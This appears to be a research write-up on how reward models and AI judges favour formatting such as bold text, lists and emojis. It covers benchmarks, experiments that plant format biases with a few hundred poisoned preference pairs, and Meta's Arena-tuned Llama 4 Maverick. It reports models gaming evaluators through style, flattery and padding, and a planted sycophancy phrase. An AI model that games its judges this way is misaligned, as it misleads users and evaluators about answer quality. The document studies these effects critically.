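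Human and model preferences differed much more on some other features. Reward models picked a padded, longer version 60.1% of the time, and people picked it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Structure was unusual among the tested features because the reward models' strong preference for it closely resembled people's.

Reward models can have a low miscalibration rate without having learned when structure suits a question. If people chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, a program that always chose it would disagree with them on only 10.5%. The reward models did worse, disagreeing on 12.6% to 15%. If they had chosen prose as often as people did but at random, they would have disagreed on about 19%. This suggests that their choices of prose matched people's only somewhat better than chance.

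The majority votes also overstate how much the raters agreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped five structure pairs because of ties or fully split votes, then calculated an agreement rate of 80.7% for the rest, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The raters were therefore unanimous on only about 42% of the remaining pairs and split two to one on the others. If they agreed equally often whichever version won, about 74% of individual votes went to the structured version, which is still a clear preference.

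### Where the reward models' preference for structure comes from

All four reward models were trained on Skywork's collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They treat the labels as human choices, but the collection merges several datasets, including OffsetBias's debiasing data, so the percentage does not cleanly measure what ordinary users like.

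The training labels and the new ratings are both evidence that list bias is not purely a machine error. The reward models learned to favour structure from annotators who favoured it, and a separate group of people later made similar choices on the edited pairs. A developer who wanted the reward model to agree with these raters would have little reason to remove its preference for structure.

The rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the test could occur even if the reward models learned the preference for structure accurately. The 65.5% comes from answers that also differed in content, which sometimes outweighed the format. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would give structure a bonus of about 0.64, the natural logarithm of 65.5/34.5. The two versions in an edited pair are supposed to differ only in format, so this bonus should make the structured version win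 almost every time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues find evidence of exaggeration when they average all five features. On the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. That average includes features that people disliked, such as jargon, and doesn't represent the result for structure specifically, which people liked.

Differences in content may also explain why structure influenced these raters so strongly when lists had only a small weight in the Arena votes. Arena voters compare different answers, so a factual mistake or a missing suggestion can easily matter more than the bullets. A rater who sees the same content twice has little besides format to judge, so even a mild preference can decide the choice.

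The test conditions probably also strengthened the preference. Raters were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which few people do when they ask a chatbot something. The prompts were also short, self-contained questions. Requests for a story or a letter of condolence, where bullets would be out of place, might have produced very different ratings.

An example from the vagueness test suggests that people don't always prefer structured answers. The question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. One answer discussed a few methods in paragraphs, while the vague one was mostly a list of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization", with little detail under each. The human majority preferred the paragraphs, but the preference model preferred the labelled points. The pair was meant to test vagueness, but the answers also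 differ in structure, so part of the model's apparent preference for vague answers may be a preference for lists.

### Can formatting beat a correct answer?

A preference for formatting does limited harm when the answers have equal content, but it is a more serious fault when it makes a judge choose a wrong answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles.

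The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so differences in style between models wouldn't reveal which was correct. On safety prompts, "correct" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

Each correct and incorrect answer has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Every correct version is compared with every incorrect one, for nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three groups.

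They tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows the accuracy of five of them in percent, where random guessing would score 50.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| OffsetBias | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

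Skywork's model had the highest overall average in the test, yet it chose the wrong answer in more than half of the hard comparisons. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, was by contrast more accurate when the wrong answer was the elaborate one, which suggests that it favours shorter or plainer answers. The emoji results also show that style bias doesn't always favour more style.

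These scores measure style as a whole much more than they measure the effect of Markdown. Hard accuracy averages three comparisons, two of which set a concise correct answer against a detailed wrong one. On general-knowledge prompts, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406 or more. Only the third comparison, between a detailed correct answer in plain text and a detailed wrong one with Markdown, comes close to testing formatting alone. OffsetBias beats FsfairX on the hard comparisons even though it has the stronger list bias. This could happen if length, which its developers had tried to correct for, matters most in those comparisons.

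Style can beat correctness when the bonus for style is larger than the penalty for a factual error. One *RM-Bench* prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model called URM gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly named quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in its place. When the wrong sentence gained a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01 and the remark raised it by 0.19, so even a small style bonus put the wrong answer ahead.

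Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in Nemotron-340B, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only on safety prompts. In mathematics and programming, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Style is most likely to decide the result in areas like these, where the reward model can barely detect mistakes.

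The study also looked for effects on trained chatbots by using PPO to train a policy on each of four reward models. Policies whose reward models did better on the hard general-knowledge comparisons lost less of their score when an automatic benchmark controlled for length and Markdown. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but the trend is consistent with the idea that a policy learns its reward model's style preferences.

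### Results from newer benchmarks

*BiasReducer*, a September 2026 paper by a different team, Liu and colleagues, tests five open reward models on the hard part of *RM-Bench* and on two other benchmarks. The team mainly wants to correct the models, but first reports how the unedited versions perform. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, all prompts | General knowledge only | Safety only | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
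|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 31.5 | 83.9 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 32.6 | 93.7 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 16.5 | 79.1 | 20.3 | 63.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3 | 19.1 | 76.7 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 30.5 | 89.9 | 34.1 | 70.1 |

The gap between safety and general knowledge supports the explanation that style matters less when mistakes are easy to see. On average, the models chose the right answer in 85% of the hard safety comparisons and only 26% of the hard general-knowledge ones. The difference between a refusal and instructions for doing harm is obvious, so a more elaborate style rarely changes the outcome. A single false statement in a fluent paragraph is much easier to miss. The averages for all prompts hide this gap because a third of the prompts are about safety.

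Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from the Arena's 140k dataset, without rewriting any answers. They selected 1,000 pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. The reward models scored the voter's choice higher in 32.8% of pairs on average, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

The 32.8% figure doesn't isolate Markdown bias. Both answers in a pair may have the same amount of Markdown, or none, and differ only in length. When the amounts differ, the benchmark can't separate the effect of the Markdown from that of the extra text. The answers also come from different chatbots and may differ in accuracy.

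The selection also makes a low score more likely, because the benchmark keeps only votes that went against the longer answer. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 65 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 30% of the time. They would choose the shorter answer in 44 pairs, correctly in 24.5 and mistakenly in 19.5. A perfect judge would then agree with only 56% of the votes that the benchmark keeps. These numbers are invented, but they show why no judge should be expected to score 100%. Four of the five models scored well below even 56%, so they probably do favour longer and more formatted answers too much.

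JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, uses rewritten answers to test whether superficial qualities mislead a judge. *BiasReducer* reports an average over seven of these qualities: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, flattery, sentiment and concreteness. The five reward models scored between 57.8% and 73.9%. None of the seven is called formatting, although "beauty" may overlap with it, and a single average can't show how much formatting contributed. The benchmark is better evidence that reward models respond to superficial features in general than that they respond to Markdown.

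All of these scores come from reward models, and four of the five in the *BiasReducer* table come from projects published in 2024. On evaluators more generally, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wu and Aji, in which answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The stylistic flaws in that study were in length and grammar, so it doesn't show whether formatting can outweigh correctness. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite it alongside *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, when they warn that biased AI judges can distort an evaluation's conclusions. A direct test of Markdown would give an AI judge a correct plain answer and an equally long incorrect one with headers and bold text.

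### What an edit changes besides the formatting

Comparing an answer with an edited copy accurately measures the effect of formatting only if the edit leaves the content unchanged. Bold text is the easiest format to test this way because a researcher can delete the asterisks and leave every word in place. The high win rates for bold are therefore the most convincing of Zhang and colleagues' results.

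Removing a list is harder because the items may need to be rewritten as sentences. Suppose an answer about a vacuum cleaner has the bullets "cheap" and "light" under "Pros" and the bullet "noisy" under "Cons". If a researcher deletes only the list marks and line breaks, the result is "Pros cheap light Cons noisy", not "It's cheap and light, but noisy." A judge that prefers the bullets to the stripped version may do so only because they are easier to read. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they removed each format, so their list results could include some of this effect.

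The choice of answers may also favour formatting. The test began with answers that a model had already written as lists, so many of the prompts probably suited a list. If the test had started with good prose and turned it into bullets, the same judge could have picked the bulleted version less often.

Rewriting with a language model avoids the clumsy fragments but can change the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate the structure edit with a sentence about exercise, in which "improved mood" becomes "Mood elevation". This change is harmless, but a longer rewrite is more likely to drop a qualification or add a detail.

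For *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown from each answer without altering the content. The correct programming answers shrank by about 5%, from 664 tokens to 628, which the lost symbols could plausibly explain. The correct safety answers shrank by 55%, from 385 tokens to 172. Markdown symbols are unlikely to make up more than half of an answer, so GPT-4o almost certainly removed some of the text as well. Even the comparison that comes closest to isolating Markdown therefore includes a difference in length, and probably in content.

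Double rewriting should reduce this problem, but only if both instructions work as intended. In the appendix by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the prompt for removing structure is identical to the prompt for removing flattery. It is an instruction to remove language that agrees with the user, and it doesn't mention structure. This is probably a copying error, because two equally structured versions would be unlikely to produce an 89.5% preference. But the instruction GPT-4o received is unknown, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly from the published prompts.

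## How a few hundred biased examples change a reward model and the chatbot trained on it

The reward models in the edited-pair tests had already been trained on data that mixed many influences, so those tests couldn't show how much biased data it takes to produce a preference for bold text or lists. To test this, Zhang and colleagues deleted formatted answers from a training set and added a small, known number of pairs in which the formatted answer wins. They then measured the effect on a reward model and on the chatbots trained on its scores.

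### The injection experiment

Zhang and colleagues built the training set from UltraFeedback, keeping the 71,600 pairs of answers whose GPT-4 scores differed by more than 1.0. They then deleted all samples containing the format under study and trained a baseline reward model on the rest.

Each added pair was edited to show the same answer with and without bold text or a list. The researchers labelled the formatted version as preferred every time, without having a person or AI judge compare the two. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, for one pass through each mixture and tested it on the same edited pairs used to test the earlier preference models.

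The table shows the win rate of the formatted version in percent. In every row except the last, the two figures come from different reward models, because each model received only one kind of added pair.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 57.5 | 51 |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66 | 74 |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88 | 77.5 |
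| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5 |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 500 and 1,000 | 83 | 80 |

At 0.70%, a training batch of 128 pairs contains, on average, fewer than one added pair. The numbers of added pairs may be smaller than the table suggests, because the paper is unclear whether 71,600 is the count before or after formatted answers were deleted. In a later experiment, deleting every pair with bold text or a list removed 57% of the data. If the same share was removed here, about 31,000 pairs were left, and 0.70% of them is about 215.

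About 100 list pairs raised the win rate for lists by 20 points, and the next 900 added only 8 more. Bold text needed more pairs, with most of the rise coming between 250 and 500. The exact shape of both curves is uncertain because each win rate has a margin of error of up to 7 points, and Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each number of pairs, with no repeated training runs. The first increase for bold, from 57.5% to 61%, could easily be chance, but the rise to 88% is too large to be explained that way.

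They also describe the baseline's 57.5% for bold as a significant remaining bias, but it is only just outside the range that chance would produce for a neutral reward model. If the bias is real, it may come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which uses bold text in more than 40% of its answers.

The test pairs came from the same editing process as the added pairs, which makes the table harder to interpret. If removing a list leaves awkward fragments, a reward model could learn to penalize the fragments instead of rewarding the list. The baseline's 51% suggests that the reward model wasn't penalizing fragments before the injection, but it could have used them as a cue afterwards. A chatbot's own plain answers contain no traces of editing, so the later tests on chatbots are better evidence that the preference is for the format.

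### Why so few pairs may be enough

Zhang and colleagues didn't test why a few hundred pairs have such a large effect, but the way reward models learn suggests an explanation. In an ordinary pair, the preferred and rejected answers differ in facts, length, tone and many other ways. Training adjusts how the reward model scores all these differences at once, so only a small part of each correction applies to formatting. In an added pair, the answers differ almost only in format, so nearly the whole correction applies to formatting.

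The corrections also all increase the bonus for formatting. In ordinary data, the formatted answer sometimes loses, which limits the bonus. If it wins every time, a larger bonus always lowers the training penalty, so the bonus keeps growing until training stops. In *BA-DPO*, a proposed correction to DPO, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) note the same problem when estimating a separate bias for each annotator. The estimate grows without limit if an annotator always chose the answer with the feature.

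And as in the earlier edited-pair tests, a high win rate may reflect only a small bonus.

A reward model probably learns a format bias more easily when its training data contains no contrary examples, but it can learn one with them present. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without deleting any formatted answers or adding any edited pairs. Its win rates were 89% for bold and 92.5% for lists, at least as high as after the largest injections. It learned this preference from the ordinary UltraFeedback data, in which formatted answers sometimes lose. The injection experiment shows that biased pairs can cause a format preference, but a developer could get the same preference without adding any.

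Li and colleagues report the same 89% and 92.5% for their uncorrected reward model, but say its training data included the added bold and list pairs. In the original experiment, adding both kinds of pair gave 83% and 80%. Their other two baselines also match the earlier paper's to the decimal. Li and colleagues almost certainly reused the published numbers, so their table doesn't independently confirm the results.

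In a different experiment, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the pairs in a training set, putting it in the preferred answer 70% of the time and in the rejected answer otherwise. An ordinary reward model trained on this data picked the better answer in 86.4% of unaltered test pairs. Adding the phrase to the worse answers lowered its accuracy to 79.7%. The experiment tested flattery rather than formatting, but it shows that a bias planted throughout the training data can leave most comparisons between answers with different content unchanged.

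### Best-of-n raises formatting slowly

Zhang and colleagues next had Llama 3 8B Instruct generate up to 256 answers to each of 805 AlpacaEval prompts and about 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then used their reward models to pick the highest-scoring answer. With the reward model trained on both kinds of added pair, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

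These increases are much smaller than they would be if formatting decided every choice. If a model had a 42.8% chance of using bold text on every prompt, a set of eight answers would include at least one with bold text about 99% of the time. A reward model that always chose bold text when it was available would therefore raise the share to about 99%, but choosing from even 256 answers raised it only to 51.9%.

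One likely reason is that the answers also differed in content, which often affected the score more than the bold text did. Another is that formatting depends on the prompt. If the model nearly always uses bold headings in travel plans and never uses them in one-word answers, drawing more samples for either kind of prompt rarely produces both a bold and a plain answer to choose between.

The amount of formatting increased with all four reward models that the researchers tried, including the baseline.

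### Why the baseline reward model also increased formatting

The same thing happened with offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest and lowest scorers for each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. They did this with four reward models: the baseline, one with added bold pairs, one with added list pairs and one with both. All four resulting chatbots used more bold text and more lists than the original Llama model. The chatbot trained using the reward model with added bold pairs used more bold text than the one trained using the baseline, so the added pairs contributed to the increase.

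Zhang and colleagues conclude from the baseline's result that deleting formatted training data doesn't solve the problem. But the baseline was neutral on lists in the edited-pair test, at 51%, so a direct preference for lists is an unlikely cause. If answers with lists tend to have more useful content, a reward model that scores only content would still give them higher scores on average, and DPO would make lists more common.

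Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition that covers this case. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the proof applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Suppose a share p of the starting model's answers to a prompt contain a list. Training to the ideal policy changes this share by:

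p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over answers with a list, m₀ is the same average over answers without one, and Z is the average over all answers. r is an answer's reward, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Lists become more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. When the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near its starting point, this means that answers with lists have the higher average reward.

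Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain a list, lists get a bonus of 0.2, the answers are otherwise equal and β is 0.1. As in the earlier drift-penalty calculation, training to the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, which raises the list rate to about 76%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a bonus of 0.2 means that the list version would win only 55% of comparisons with an equal answer in prose.

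m₁ and m₀ are averages over whole answers, so the effect on the policy is the same whether an answer with a list scores higher because of the list or because of its content. An edited-pair test measures only the direct effect of the format, so a reward model can pass the test and still increase formatting in the policy's answers.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model uses lists in half of its answers to a prompt, and close to zero when it uses them in almost all or almost none. Training then has few contrasting answers to compare. With a weak drift penalty, m₁ and m₀ depend heavily on a few very high-scoring answers, so the direction of the change can differ from what you would expect from the average rewards.

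Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. On roughly 30–40% of them, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the belief. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. If formatting works the same way, optimizing against a single reward model could make lists more common in answers about packing for a trip and less common in letters of condolence.

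### Online training increases formatting more

Llama 3 8B Instruct already formatted heavily, so Zhang and colleagues compared training methods starting from a plainer model that had only been instruction-tuned. They used the reward model trained on both kinds of added pair. Offline DPO trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO, the online version, split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the newest policy wrote the answers for each round. PPO was also online.

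The table also includes two models that other groups, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, trained from the same starting model without the added pairs. The bold and list figures are percentages of answers. MATH is a mathematics benchmark, and the AlpacaEval score is a win rate judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length.

| Model | Bold | Lists | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 26.96 | 30.0 | 10.2 |
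| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 31.4 | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 41.5 | 48.74 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.85 | 57.44 | 30.6 | 33.4 |

Iterative DPO raised the share of answers containing bold text from under 0.5% to over 25%. After its first round, which used 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy formatted about as much as the offline policy did after all 60,000. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that more data of the same kind eventually adds little bias, while new answers from the changing policy keep adding to it.

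The number of samples per prompt helps explain why fresh answers matter, because bold text can influence a preference pair only if at least one of the sampled answers contains it. The starting model used bold text in 0.37% of answers, so a set of five would include a bold answer less than 2% of the time, or for about 370 prompts in a round of 20,000. At 4.2%, the rate after offline DPO, this would happen 19% of the time, or for about 3,900 prompts. If the rate reached 20%, it would happen 67% of the time. An online policy that has reached 4.2% therefore gives the reward model about ten times as many chances to choose bold text in the next round as the starting model did. Offline DPO keeps using the starting model's samples, so it does not get this increase. The calculation assumes the same bold rate for every prompt, and the numbers would be lower if bold text were concentrated in a few kinds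 of answer.

A second difference between the two methods could also have increased formatting. The drift penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from a reference model. In iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced that reference with the newest policy at each round, so the policy could drift by the full amount in each of the three rounds. In the earlier example, one round raises the list rate from 30% to 76%. A second round with a new reference would raise it to 96%, and a third to more than 99%. Zhang and colleagues changed the answers and the reference together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed.

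Actual training changed the policies much less than this. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of a list by about 2.2, which is what the formula gives for a bonus of only 0.08. PPO started with a much weaker drift penalty (β = 0.01), for which the formula would predict lists in almost every answer, but its policy used them in only 46.9%. The formula applies to a perfectly flexible policy trained to completion, and these runs lasted one or two passes through the data.

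### How much of the increase came from the added pairs?

Zhang and colleagues report no online run with the baseline reward model, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from the added pairs and how much would have happened with ordinary training. The ordinary increase may be large, since RLHFlow's model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, compared with 26.9% for the deliberately biased run. OpenRLHF's model used bold text in only 7.85%, but had more lists than any other model in the table. Both groups used reward models trained on more preference data, and either dataset may have contained biases.

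*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a similar effect in a few example answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3. After DPO with GRM, an uncorrected reward model, the answers were longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks. Gemma 2 also added lists that the question didn't need. These examples don't show how common the change is, but here too the formatting increased without planted pairs.

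The benchmark scores are consistent with the idea that format is easier to change than content. Iterative DPO raised the bold rate by more than 26 points, while the MATH score moved by less than one. MATH is an incomplete test of content here, because the training prompts weren't chosen to teach mathematics and the answers may have improved in other ways. The AlpacaEval score tripled, but GPT-4 is the judge and the score is adjusted only for length. GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold text in the edited-pair test, so the new formatting may account for part of the gain.

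### When labels favour Markdown but training barely adds any

Offline DPO doesn't always increase formatting, even when people's choices favour it. Ferrara and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgements by 227 human annotators. When only one answer contained Markdown, the annotators chose it about 73% of the time. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, they chose the longer one about as often.

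DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer and the larger model's 68 tokens longer. The share of answers with Markdown went from 58.3% to 61.8% in the small model and from 56.0% to 56.7% in the larger one, but both changes are within the margin of error. The introduction to *BA-DPO* groups Markdown with the biases that DPO amplifies, but these rates don't support that.

The annotators may mostly have wanted longer answers, which often contain more Markdown. The Arena regressions support this, since lists lost most of their weight once length was included. Ferrara and colleagues also adjusted the Markdown rate to the starting model's mix of answer lengths, which excluded any formatting that came only from longer answers. They had already fine-tuned the starting models on the answers most annotators preferred, so the models may have learned some of the preference before DPO began.

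The two experiments also used different answers. Zhang and colleagues ran offline DPO on the starting model's own samples, whereas the other experiment used MultiPref, a fixed set of existing answers. Training a policy to prefer Markdown in answers it didn't generate may change its own writing less.

The labels did have some effect. In both models, the scores implied by the DPO policy's probabilities predicted the annotators' choices about 7 percentage points more accurately on pairs that differed in Markdown than on other pairs. The policies had learned something about the preference, but it didn't noticeably change their own writing.

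In the same study, Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias that had a much larger effect. They added a signature with a first name to every answer and simulated annotators who favoured women's names about as strongly as the real ones favoured Markdown. DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from about 50% to 96% in the small model, and from 46.5% to 96.7% in the larger one. The simulated annotators responded to the name itself, which was unrelated to the rest of the answer. Markdown is tied to length and content, which may be why a similarly strong preference for it in the raw votes had so little effect.

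### Other prompts, formats and models

The preference for bold text that the added pairs introduced carried over to new prompts. The researchers made these pairs the same way as the edited test pairs, which use Arena prompts, but they trained the policies on UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on AlpacaEval prompts. With offline DPO, the policy trained using the reward model with added bold pairs still wrote more bold text on AlpacaEval than the one trained using the baseline reward model.

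However, all three sources consist mainly of general requests to a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues don't break the rates down by type of request. The overall rates would look the same whether a policy had added bold text only to explanations and instructions, where it was already common, or also to stories and personal letters.

It is harder to tell whether a bias for one format spreads to another. The dose experiments measured the effect of bold pairs only on bold text and of list pairs only on lists. In the first DPO experiment, the reward model with only bold pairs added also increased lists, and the one with only list pairs added also increased bold text. But the baseline increased both without any added pairs, so these increases aren't evidence of spread.

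Training aimed at one feature can change another. OffsetBias's list bias, for example, grew after training against other biases. When Ferrara and colleagues strongly penalized length in training the small Qwen model, its answers shrank to 138 tokens on average, but the share with Markdown rose to 70%.

The injection results come from 8-billion-parameter models released in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to run models the size of Llama 70B. A larger reward model might recognize good content better and so give formatting less weight, or it might learn the bias from even fewer examples.

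The figure of a few hundred pairs also depends on using artificial pairs, in which both answers have the same words but different formatting. Such pairs are rare in ordinary preference data, where the two answers usually come from separate attempts at the prompt. Five hundred ordinary pairs in which the formatted answer wins would probably have a smaller effect than the 500 in the experiment, but a real dataset can contain many thousands of them.

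## The emoji-heavy Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena leaderboard

Researchers in the training experiments knew which biased pairs they had added, but companies rarely disclose that much about their own chatbots. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on the Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis, while the version it offered for download ranked around 32nd. The two versions differed in much more than formatting, so the gap in rank doesn't prove that voters reward formatting.

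### A high score for a model that nobody could download

Meta released Maverick, a mid-size model, on 5 April 2025. The company's announcement cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena scores follow the Elo scale, on which a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of votes against the other model.

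Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on the Arena than elsewhere. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert, who wrote the textbook on preference training, called the Arena version's character "juvenile" but found the released version smart and reasonable in tone. He adds that people saw the difference even when they gave the released version Meta's recommended system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A missing prompt therefore doesn't explain the difference.

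Meta disclosed in fine print that it had given the Arena a version "optimized for conversationality". The model's name on the site, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a hint, but as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, it did not show that the score belonged to a different model from the one readers could download. heise online and The Verge both report that the Arena had no explicit rule against entering custom versions.

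The Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, reproduced the statement on his blog on 8 April. The Arena promised to update its leaderboard policies and to add the downloadable version. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes.

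By 11 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) notes that it was below several older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. That doesn't necessarily make it a poor model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) points out that leaderboard scores were often very close together, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A drop of 30 places can therefore exaggerate the difference in votes.

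### What the published answers looked like

The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emojis, but gives no counts. A reader's comment on the newsletter thezvi is more detailed but also an impression. The commenter found that nearly every answer opened by praising the question. Simple questions often received 1,000 words or more, with emojis, pointless numbered lists, unnecessary bold text and a "wacky" persona, and the actual answer might come after 500 words. The commenter speculates that this delay helps the model because voters are less likely to notice a wrong sum in the middle of a long text than in the first line.

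In an example from Surge AI, someone asked Maverick "what time is it?" and the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of the time. A chatbot without access to a clock could have said so in one sentence. Surge AI doesn't show a competing answer or a vote, so the example illustrates the style but doesn't show that anyone preferred it. The company also sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing a site that collects judgements from unpaid volunteers.

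Its other examples do include the result of the vote, but they are not about Maverick. In one, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one over an answer that correctly said they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge AI says the voter chose the wrong answer because it looked more confident, but the vote doesn't show the voter's reason.

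The company also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, much more often than the experts in *Search Arena* disagreed with users. The *Search Arena* comparison left out ties, which could explain some of the difference. A reviewer who calls a close battle a tie disagrees with a voter who picked a winner, even if neither made a mistake.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *llama does not look good 4 anything*, found the published Maverick answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad". He sees the model as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He thinks Meta may have aimed at the Arena's rankings directly or used a similar ranking process during fine-tuning. The second possibility matters because a reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs could have produced much the same style, even if nobody at Meta was trying to win on the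 Arena.

Counting the emojis in all 2,000 battles would show how often Maverick used them, but not how many votes it gained by using them. If almost all of Maverick's answers were long, flattering and full of emojis, the battles contain few plain ones for comparison.

### Meta's two explanations

Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". She described this one as optimized for chat and said that it "also performs well on LMArena". Her description makes the high score sound like a side effect of making the model better at conversation.

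Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct on a podcast a few weeks later. In a passage that Willison quotes, he says it was "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He was criticizing the Arena as easy to game and too far from what people do in Meta's products. But his remark also suggests that Meta knew how to raise a model's score without improving the model it planned to release.

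Neither account explains how the tuning worked, and Meta did not publish its training recipe. The company could have trained the model against a reward model that favoured this style, had it imitate cheerful example answers, or given it different instructions. The injection experiments show that the first method can produce heavy formatting, but that doesn't mean Meta used it.

Meta also faced an accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this and said users saw uneven quality because hosting services were still setting up the new models. His denial doesn't settle the dispute about the Arena, because users there write their own prompts and there is no answer key to train on.

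### How private testing can select for voters' taste

A developer can also benefit from voters' taste without training on it, by testing several versions of a model and publishing the one that scores highest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena records of 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested as many as 27 private variants in one month before the Llama 4 release. They argue that the Arena let a few favoured companies test variants privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models did.

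Private testing works like best-of-n sampling, with models in place of answers and voters in place of the reward model. If voters prefer the chattier or more heavily formatted variants, choosing the highest-scoring variant will select that style, even if the developer doesn't know what voters like.

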